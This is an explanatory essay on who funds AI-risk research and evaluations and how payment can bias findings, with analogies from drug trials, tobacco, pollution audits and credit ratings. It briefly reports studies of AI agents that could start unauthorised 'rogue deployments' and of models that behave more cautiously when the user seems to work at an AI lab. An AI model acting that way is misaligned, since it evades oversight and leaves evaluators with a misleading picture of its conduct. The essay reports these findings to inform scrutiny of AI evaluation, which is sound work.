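# Who pays for public information about AI risk, and how payment shapes it

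## What is being paid for, and who pays now?

Public information about AI risk is the published evidence that people outside an AI company can use to judge how dangerous its systems are or may become. Legislators use it when they write rules, and businesses use it when they decide which systems to trust. Much of it concerns frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Readers rarely pay for it. Philanthropists, the AI companies themselves, governments, and customers or advertisers fund the work, and each has some interest in the findings.

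The money buys research, evaluations and forecasts. Risk research covers how AI systems behave and how harm could follow. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models respond differently to different people. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. People who test models may therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

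An evaluation is a structured test or review of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards contain it. METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published its first Frontier Risk Report in the spring of 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies use them. METR studied AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

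Forecasts estimate what AI will do and when. For example, METR expected in its report that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. Other forecasts give a date or a probability for an event, such as AI becoming able to do most paid work.

### Why readers do not cover the cost

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without using it up and if it is hard to keep others from using it. A published finding meets both conditions, because a million people can read it without using it up and the first few readers can repeat it to everyone else.

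Suppose a study of some AI risk costs $1 million and is worth $10 to each of a million readers. The total benefit is $10 million, so the study is worth doing. A reader who paid for it alone, though, would spend $1 million to get $10 of benefit. If every reader paid $1, the study would be funded and each reader would be $9 better off. But one reader's dollar will almost never decide whether the study goes ahead. Readers who keep their dollar still get the study if enough others pay, and if too few pay, contributing would gain them nothing. If every reader reasons this way, nobody pays and the study isn't done.

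A publisher can put a study behind a paywall, but the main finding often fits in two sentences, and the first subscriber to repeat them gives away much of what others would have bought. A paywall that held would leave people who don't pay unwarned, even though one more reader costs almost nothing to serve. Some of the benefit also reaches people who never read the study. If it leads a company to fix a dangerous fault, everyone the fault might have harmed gains, and the publisher has no way to charge them.

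Information is also hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth before seeing it, and once they have seen it they don't need to pay. Subscriptions partly solve this, since subscribers pay for a publisher's record rather than for any one finding, but a new organisation with no record has less to offer them.

This argument covers only buyers whose own stake is small. An investor with a billion dollars in AI shares might value the same study at $3 million and commission it alone. But that investor would choose a question relevant to those shares and would have good reason to keep the answer private.

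A budget of $1 million is reasonable for this kind of work. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes being asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To do it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Ten flaws would use up at least half of the imaginary budget before anyone had run a model.

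### The four payers

One organisation can draw on all four sources of money. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, lists funders of each kind on *Funders*, the page where it discloses its larger donations and contracts. Its biggest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. Of that, $22.7 million came in October 2026. The contracts include work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, for the EU's AI Office and a British government department, and for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch AI says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it gives no amounts for these contracts, so an outsider cannot work out how much any one company paid.

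Governments also do the work themselves. Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems.

| Payer | What it buys | What it wants | A recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic donors | Running costs, staff, chosen projects | Progress on a cause, often the prevention of catastrophe | METR |
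| AI companies | Tests of their own models, new benchmarks | Early warning of faults; the trust of customers and regulators | Epoch AI, for OpenAI's work on FrontierMath, a mathematics test |
| Governments | In-house testing, outside advice | Knowledge for policy and national security | AI Security Institute |
| Customers and advertisers | Commissioned research, subscriptions, advertising space | Help with their own decisions; for advertisers, readers' attention | Scientific American, through subscriptions |

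These categories overlap in practice. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that donors, AI companies and evaluators share money and staff. Some payment is in kind. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. Neither side pays a fee, but METR could not have written its risk report without the access.

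### Tracing the funders

The most direct evidence on who funds evaluations comes from a 2026 mapping study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* The researchers collected 75 public system cards, the documents that companies publish with their models to report tests and known risks. They linked each of the 519 evaluations cited in those cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The companies ran 68% of the evaluations internally, or about 350, and other organisations ran the remaining 165 or so.

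The same few outside evaluators worked on models from several companies, and some received money from those companies. Their funding also came repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if it had been allocated to evaluators at random.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced funding through what evaluators and funders disclose, but they leave a good deal undisclosed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that outside evaluations almost always take place under confidential, separately negotiated contracts. They also note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, which means nobody can look up who funds those testers. Disclosures can also omit smaller donations. Epoch AI, for example, lists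 only those of $70,000 or more.

It is hard to say whether these gaps make the measured concentration too high or too low. The true concentration is higher if the hidden money comes from the same few donors and companies, and lower if it comes from many small or anonymous donors. Starting from system cards also affects the result, because companies decide which tests to cite in them, so academic tests of public models count only if a company mentions them. The 68% is not a share of spending or effort, since a quick benchmark run counts as much as a review that took months.

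Even with those limits, the finding is informative about who pays, though it does not establish that any funder changed a result. Other accounts of the field are broadly consistent with the finding. Brundage and colleagues describe assessment organisations as generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes a little too far in claiming that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, since government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release, though with the companies' consent.

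### How many people do the work

The best available estimate, from Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, is that "a few hundred" full-time staff at specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes focus on assessing the safety of frontier AI. Their approximate figures for individual organisations are 21 to 50 people at METR; 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that concentrates on deception by AI systems; and over 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute, which had £66 million a year.

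*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a separate count from September 2025, lists 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo, which is consistent with the other count, but only 50 at the AI Security Institute. The two counts may differ in whom they include, or the institute may have grown. Either way, these three organisations had between 100 and 170 people in total, so the estimate of a few hundred depends on smaller groups about which less is known.

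The total has probably risen since January, because METR at least has been hiring, but demand has risen too. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, and reports that too few people have the skills to do them. In October, Anthropic planned to give employee-like access to six METR staff, a number equal to about a fifth of METR's headcount a year earlier. In a field this small, one large donor's decision can noticeably change how much work gets done.

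### Where payment can have an effect

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Other payers hold some of the same powers. Payers may affect which questions are studied, how the work is framed, what is published and how credible it seems. METR's risk report can illustrate all four effects.

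Question selection is the choice of what to study. METR examined AI agents at work inside companies, whereas most earlier assessments had looked at a single model at the time of its public release. Other subjects have received almost no study. Brundage and colleagues found that tests using non-public information mostly concern biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. A payer can help create such a gap without disputing any result.

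Framing covers the comparisons, thresholds, emphasis and wording used to present a result. Both "AI agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment" and "AI agents could not hide a large rogue deployment" fairly describe what METR found. A newspaper that printed only the first would leave a very different impression from a company that quoted only the second.

Publication control is the power of a funder or company to delay, redact or prevent the release of a finding. METR drew partly on incidents that companies had reported to it privately. A company that could veto publication of those incidents could make its record look cleaner. This is a risk in arrangements of this kind, not evidence that it happened here. Outsiders usually cannot check, because they rarely see the contracts that set publication rights.

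Perceived credibility is how much people trust a finding, given what they know about its source. It can fall even when the money changed nothing. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety work. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could give someone a reason to prefer one finding over another, whether or not it did. Under METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable person would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail of a conflict.

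## How can money change what is learned without anyone lying?

A payer can change what the public learns even when every researcher is honest and every published sentence is true. The payer often makes some of the decisions about which questions to study, which researchers to support, how to design the test, which evaluator to hire and which results to release. There is usually a respectable reason for each decision, so the effect is hard to spot from any single study.

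### Choosing the questions

Suppose a company that sells a chatbot has money for one study. It could find out whether the chatbot helps people build weapons, or whether heavy users come to depend on it. Finding that it helps build weapons would lead to a better filter, while finding that users become dependent might mean that customers ought to use the product less. The company pays for the weapons study, and honest researchers do it well and find little danger. The public learns more about the weapons risk but nothing new about dependence. This does harm if readers take the result as good news about the chatbot in general, or assume that a risk nobody has studied must be small.

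The example is plausible. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked AI risks, and notes that AI developers generally see engaging users as good.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such gaps using 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended, and gave less attention to bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes issues in everyday use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

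The figure for the universities was 6%, though, so company money can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies hold the records of how people use their models, and academics may avoid these subjects because they lack the data. The companies also have an innocent reason to specialise, since outsiders can rarely study a model before its release. The count is also rough, because it leaves out system cards and the search for high-stakes subjects covered only titles and abstracts. Still, the companies' choice of questions has a wide influence, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

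Donors also choose which questions get studied. Three foundations supported Strauss and colleagues' study of what AI companies neglect, which an AI company would have had little reason to commission.

### Choosing the researchers

A payer can influence what is learned by choosing who works on a question, without dictating the answer. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can fund researchers whose honest methods already tend to favour its product. Without anyone changing their mind, the funded researchers do more work, become more prominent and train more students, until their methods are normal in the field. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection.

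Holman and Bruner's example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which many doctors expected to prevent heart attacks. Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard, which thought the drugs could be dangerous, counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the quicker method. Morganroth had recommended it before he took their money and kept recommending it afterwards, and in time researchers without company funding used it too. When one of the early enthusiasts found potentially deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 researchers running a large trial reported that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of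 thousands of patients, if not hundreds of thousands.

The money could have influenced Morganroth without his noticing. To exclude this kind of influence, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement.

Twenty simulated researchers choose in each round between giving a drug and withholding it. Patients do well 45% of the time with the drug and 50% without it, but the researchers don't know this. Each runs 50 to 100 trials a round of whichever option currently seems better to them. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Their methods differ, so one researcher's way of counting a success might put the drug's success rate at 49% and another's at 42%. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the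 method of someone already in the field. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials.

Holman and Bruner then add a company that, in one set of runs, funds every researcher whose method puts the drug's rate above 48%, more than three percentage points above its true rate. The money pays only for extra trials, either 20 or 100 a round. If all twenty researchers ran 75 trials and one got money for 100 more, the chance that the next newcomer copied that researcher would rise from 1 in 19 to about 1 in 9. The extra trials also give colleagues more data that make the drug look better than it is.

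Even modest funding made the researchers markedly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger sums reduced the likelihood further. If they all used the same method, the company could not select among them, and its money had no effect. Variety in methods caused some mistakes even without a company, so the funding worsened an existing weakness.

Holman and Bruner found that adding a second, independent funder could make the field less accurate. This funder supported researchers who ran more than 75 trials a round, counting those the company had paid for. A researcher with 60 trials of their own and 20 from the company would qualify, while an unfunded colleague with 70 would not, so the independent money went disproportionately to people the company had already chosen. When the funder ignored the company's trials, its money helped. A donor who supports the AI safety groups with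 the longest publication lists could make the same mistake.

The simulation probably overstates the effect in two ways. The company knows exactly how biased each researcher's method is, whereas a real funder has to guess from past papers. The simulated researchers also never discount a colleague's results because of who paid for them. Holman and Bruner show that funding alone can lead a field of honest researchers to a wrong conclusion, but a simulation can't determine how often this happens in medicine or AI.

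### Choosing the test and the threshold

Even with the question and the researchers fixed, somebody has to decide what counts as a bad result. A small calculation makes the stakes clearer. Imagine 10,000 AI models, of which 2,000 are dangerous, so that the chance of danger before any test is 20%. A test raises an alarm for 80% of the dangerous models and, wrongly, for 10% of the safe ones. That leaves 400 dangerous models and 7,200 safe ones with a clean result. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore

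400 / (400 + 7,200) ≈ 5.3%.

Now suppose that the test consists of ten dangerous tasks, and that the company asks the evaluator to raise an alarm only if the model completes at least eight, when the evaluator would have chosen five. At that threshold, the test might detect only 40% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm for 2% of safe ones. A model that passes then has a 13.3% chance of being dangerous. The company can defend its choice in good faith, because false alarms fall from 800 to 160 and each one could delay a harmless product. The evaluator runs the test correctly and reports that the model passed, but a reader who assumes the threshold was five will infer a 5.3% chance of danger.

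An evaluator also chooses whether to give a model one attempt at a task or twenty, and whether to supply it with software tools. Transluce's study suggests that the tester's apparent identity may also affect the results. Often no single choice is right, so a payer can favor the one that makes the product look safer without asking anyone to do anything improper.

### Choosing among evaluators

A company that can't set the threshold may be able to pick an evaluator who already uses the one it likes. If one evaluator raises an alarm at five tasks and another at eight, and both sincerely believe they are right, the company can hire the second. If it can see the results before it commits to an evaluator, it can also ask several and use only the most favourable report.

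Economists have studied this behaviour in finance, where they call it rating shopping. Issuers, the firms that sell bonds and similar investments, pay credit rating agencies to judge how likely those investments are to fail. They have paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias in ratings appeared only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp built a model in 2009 to explain the delay.

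They assume that every agency gives an unbiased forecast of what an asset is worth and that issuers can shop around. When the asset is simple, the agencies nearly agree and the issuer gains little by shopping. When it is complex, honest forecasts vary widely, and the highest can be far above the true value. If three forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the highest will on average be about 1.7 points too high. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it will be about 8.5 points too high. On this account, the investments of the 2000s were complex enough to make shopping worthwhile. The argument holds only if buyers fail to correct for the shopping.

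This should worry anyone who relies on tests of AI, because two careful evaluators can easily disagree about the same model. The systems are complicated and the testing methods are new.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, explicitly model the investors who use ratings. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect private signal about the investment and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. "Trusting" investors take a published rating at face value and keep their original opinion if there is none. "Sophisticated" investors understand what the issuer and the agency stand to gain, so they assume a missing rating was a bad one that the issuer refused to buy.

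Agencies in this model can lie, and they inflate a rating when the fee exceeds the future business they expect to lose if investors catch them. Inflation is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures expose it. But Bolton and colleagues also find that ratings shopping does harm even when every agency tells the truth.

If an agency's signal is right 80% of the time, one honest agency will give a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time. With two honest agencies, the chance that at least one does so is 36%. If one rating is good and the other bad, they cancel out, and the investment is again equally likely to be good or bad. But a trusting investor who sees only the good rating thinks there is an 80% chance that the investment is good.

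Bolton and colleagues found that two honest agencies produced a worse outcome overall than one, even though a second opinion should add information. The second agency gave the issuer another chance to get a rating it could use to sell to trusting investors. Those investors bought too much, and issuers sometimes set prices so high that sophisticated investors stayed away. The result depends on having enough trusting investors to make shopping for ratings profitable. Two honest agencies still did better than a single agency that inflated its ratings.

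More AI evaluators would therefore not automatically give the public better information. That depends on whether a company can read a report before deciding if anyone else sees it. A company can't withhold the findings of an evaluator that is free to publish them, but it can decide not to invite that evaluator back.

### Releasing only some results

Return to the 10,000 models, and suppose that each company may run up to three independent tests, stopping at the first clean result and publishing only that one. Three honest evaluators do the work and report accurately to the company. A dangerous model gets at least one clean result unless all three tests raise an alarm, and the chance of three alarms is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. So 48.8% of dangerous models, or 976, end up with a clean result to publish. Almost all the safe ones do too: 7,992 out of 8,000. The chance that a model with a published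 clean result is dangerous is now

976 / (976 + 7,992) ≈ 10.9%.

A reader who doesn't know about the retries still infers 5.3%, about half the true figure. One can fairly call the company's conduct misleading, but no evaluator has falsified anything, and the published result is accurate.

The average conceals some very different cases.

| What the tests found | Models | Of these, dangerous | Chance of danger |
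|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the first time | 7,600 | 400 | 5.3% |
| One alarm, then clean | 1,040 | 320 | 30.8% |
| Two alarms, then clean | 328 | 256 | 78.0% |
| **All models with a clean result to publish** | **8,968** | **976** | **10.9%** |
| Three alarms, nothing published | 1,032 | 1,024 | 99.2% |

A model that passed on the third attempt is more likely than not to be dangerous, yet its published result looks the same as that of a model that passed on the first. Allowing up to ten attempts would raise the chance that a model with a published clean result is dangerous to 18.2%. With no limit, every model would eventually pass, so a clean result would provide no information about danger.

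These figures assume that the tests err independently, but real tests often make the same mistakes. If all three always erred on the same models, retries would change nothing and the figure would stay at 5.3%, so the true figure for three similar tests is probably between 5.3% and 10.9%.

A company's silence can also be informative, but only to readers who know it had something to publish. In the earlier example of a single test, the company publishes only a clean result. Out of 10,000 models, the test raises an alarm for 1,600 dangerous ones and 800 safe ones, and their companies say nothing. A reader who knows that a company ran the test and kept quiet should put the chance of danger at 1,600 in 2,400, or about 67%. A reader who has no idea that a test took place stays at the original 20%. Someone who thinks half of all companies run the test, but can't tell which, should estimate about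 29%. Because the right estimate depends so much on what readers know about testing, Bolton and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of every rating, though this is only one of their reasons.

Something close to the retry example has happened on Chatbot Arena, an AI leaderboard that measures quality rather than danger. Members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

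Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much a retry could raise its score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so the gap was plausibly due to chance alone. A company that published only the higher score would have moved above those four models without improving its own. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

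Companies may also hold back their own research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a December 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economics team's negative findings, such as job losses, and that at least two employees had left over it. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). The accusation comes from four sources close to the company, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the unpublished work. Even if it is true, every paper the team did publish could still be sound.

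### What limits the effect

A reader who understands the selection can allow for it. Someone who knows that the company had three attempts will use the 10.9% figure and won't be misled on average. If everyone knows there was exactly one test, hiding the result achieves nothing, because readers will infer that it raised an alarm. But readers need to know how many tests were run to make this correction, and companies don't always disclose that. The correction also can't recover what the company withheld. A reader using 10.9% can't tell a model that passed at once from one that failed twice first. Readers also can't make up for a missing study of dependence by adjusting how they interpret a study of weapons.

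Funders with opposite interests can offset each other. Suppose a critic of the company also runs one independent test and publishes only alarms. If the company publishes a clean result and the critic publishes an alarm, a reader who knows that each ran one test should put the chance of danger at 30.8%. If the critic publishes nothing, the critic's test must also have been clean, and the chance falls to 1.2%. Either way, the reader learns both results. This works only if the critic can study the same model as thoroughly as the company can, and in AI an outsider usually needs the company's permission to do that. It also doesn't help with questions that neither side wants to pay for.

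Finally, an interested funder may pay for true work that nobody else would have funded. The public rarely pays for studies of AI risk, so without a company's test there would often be no test at all. Even the selected clean result in the example has some value as evidence, since it moves a well-informed reader from 20% to 10.9%. In the heart-drug case, many researchers with industry funding took leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* came largely from researchers at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Chatbot Arena. They began asking questions after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models to voters less often than its rivals. Cohere had an obvious interest in the answer, which its researchers disclosed.

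## What happened in other industries when the interested party paid?

Researchers have measured how payment by an interested party affects findings in four older industries. Drug makers sponsor trials of their own drugs, tobacco companies paid people who wrote about smoking, factories hire the firms that measure their pollution, and bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings. In all four, findings tended to favour whoever was paying. The size of the effect varies greatly, and only the pollution study was a randomised experiment, so in the other three it is harder to separate the effect of payment from what would have happened anyway.

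### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combines 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by drug or medical device makers with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

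Industry-sponsored studies found that the product worked 1.27 times as often as other studies, and they reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 60 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the values that fit the data) are 1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, and the interval there, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to be informative.

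By the usual measures, the sponsored studies were no sloppier than the others. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference in how well studies randomised their patients, hid the next treatment assignment from the staff enrolling them, followed patients up or reported all the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). A reader who checked a sponsored trial against a standard list of flaws would therefore probably miss the problem.

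A sponsor has other ways to influence a study. The reviewers' list in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) includes the framing of the question, the design, the analysis and "spin" in the conclusions. A trial that compares a new drug with too small a dose of an old one can pass every item on the checklist and still make the new drug look better than it is.

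Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, which is the main weakness of this evidence. Companies may fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, in which case sponsored trials would succeed more often without any bias. However, in six papers that checked, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.98). A better drug should improve the results and the conclusions together, so generous interpretation probably explains some of the gap. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, which seems too strong for evidence that her team graded as moderate at best.

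More recent trials show a similar pattern, even when all of them had some company money. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because these trials are highly cited, and a trial is more likely to be highly cited if the treatment works.

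The usual pattern has at least one exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combines 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and the studies without company money found larger benefits. Company-funded studies still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19 studies, against 21 of 28), although that difference could be due to chance. One possible reason for the smaller benefits is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, and an exaggerated result would cost them money.

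### Reviews of passive smoking

In a trial, the data put some limit on what the authors can say. Review authors have more freedom because they decide which studies to discuss and how much weight to give each. The tobacco industry's record shows how far conclusions can diverge when authors have that freedom.

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. Authors counted as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. Affiliated authors wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful.

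*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (BMJ, 1998) reports that 29 of 31 reviews by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry (94%) found no harm from passive smoking, compared with 10 of 75 reviews by other authors (13%). Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion.

People usually quote a much larger figure from this study, an odds ratio of 88.4, which Barnes and Bero reported after adjusting for each article's quality, peer review, topic and year. The odds here are the number of reviews that found no harm divided by the number that didn't. They were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for affiliated authors and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for everyone else, which gives an unadjusted ratio of about 94. The BMJ news item turned the adjusted figure into "88 times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. The estimate is also very imprecise, with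 an interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two affiliated reviews departed from the industry's position.

Even a sevenfold effect is far larger than any in the drug trials. After adjusting for the other factors, Barnes and Bero found that nothing else they examined, including the quality of the article, was associated with finding no harm.

The study doesn't show whether money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies may have looked for people who already doubted the danger, as drug companies did when they funded cardiologists who preferred a particular test. Some ties may also have stayed hidden, since three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. Either way, the literature looked more divided than it would have without the industry. Of all the reviews, 37% found no harm, compared with 13% of those by authors without known ties.

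In at least one case, the payer changed a conclusion. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, the tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned consultants to write review articles. One consultant first concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death, but company executives persuaded him to write instead that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the funding but not how much the company had shaped the article.

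A similar split appears outside tobacco, which could be a special case because the companies had one well-documented harm to deny and a great deal to lose. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a later study of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks and weight, found favourable results in three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry and in one of 23 with no industry sponsor. Four reviews are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. As in the drug trials, the sponsored reviews scored no worse on a standard assessment of their methods.

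### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the experiment randomly changed the way auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a certified private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports useless and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants paid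 about $480 for an audit on average, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

| | Normal system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
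| Source of the fee | The plant | A central fund raised for the study |
| Size of the fee | Negotiable, about $480 on average | About $900, set in advance |
| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings, by engineering colleges |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, about $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors, rising to $1,050 for the most accurate half |

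Random assignment kept plants from choosing a lenient auditor or threatening to replace a strict one. Because a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, their earnings did not depend on what they found, and the fee was high enough that an honest audit no longer lost money. The re-checks gave auditors a reason to do the work instead of just collecting the larger fee.

To check the accuracy of the normal audits, the researchers also sent the colleges, unannounced, to a sample of plants under the normal system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney gases, whereas the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in normal audits falsely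 showed a plant to be within the limit.

The new system reduced such false reports by 81%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new rules, so the drop didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. Some misreporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

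About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It closed or disconnected plants, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

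The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. A few plants under the normal system had very high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

A more important limitation is that every plant under the new system received random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients despite the re-checks. The experiment therefore does not show whether a central fund alone would work for AI evaluation.

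The evidence on the reward for accuracy is weaker, because the reward began only in the second year. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it did, relative to plants under the normal system. But no group of plants received the rest of the package without the reward that year, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise. The audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly only at plants under the new one. This helps to rule out the explanation that higher pay improved audits just by giving firms more money to spend on them, since the extra income would have helped at all their plants.

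Two years in two industrial areas may also not be representative, and re-checkers could start colluding with auditors over a longer period. The results still convinced Gujarat's regulator to require random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### Credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. The issuers had paid for those ratings, and many people blamed the payments, a view the evidence partly supports.

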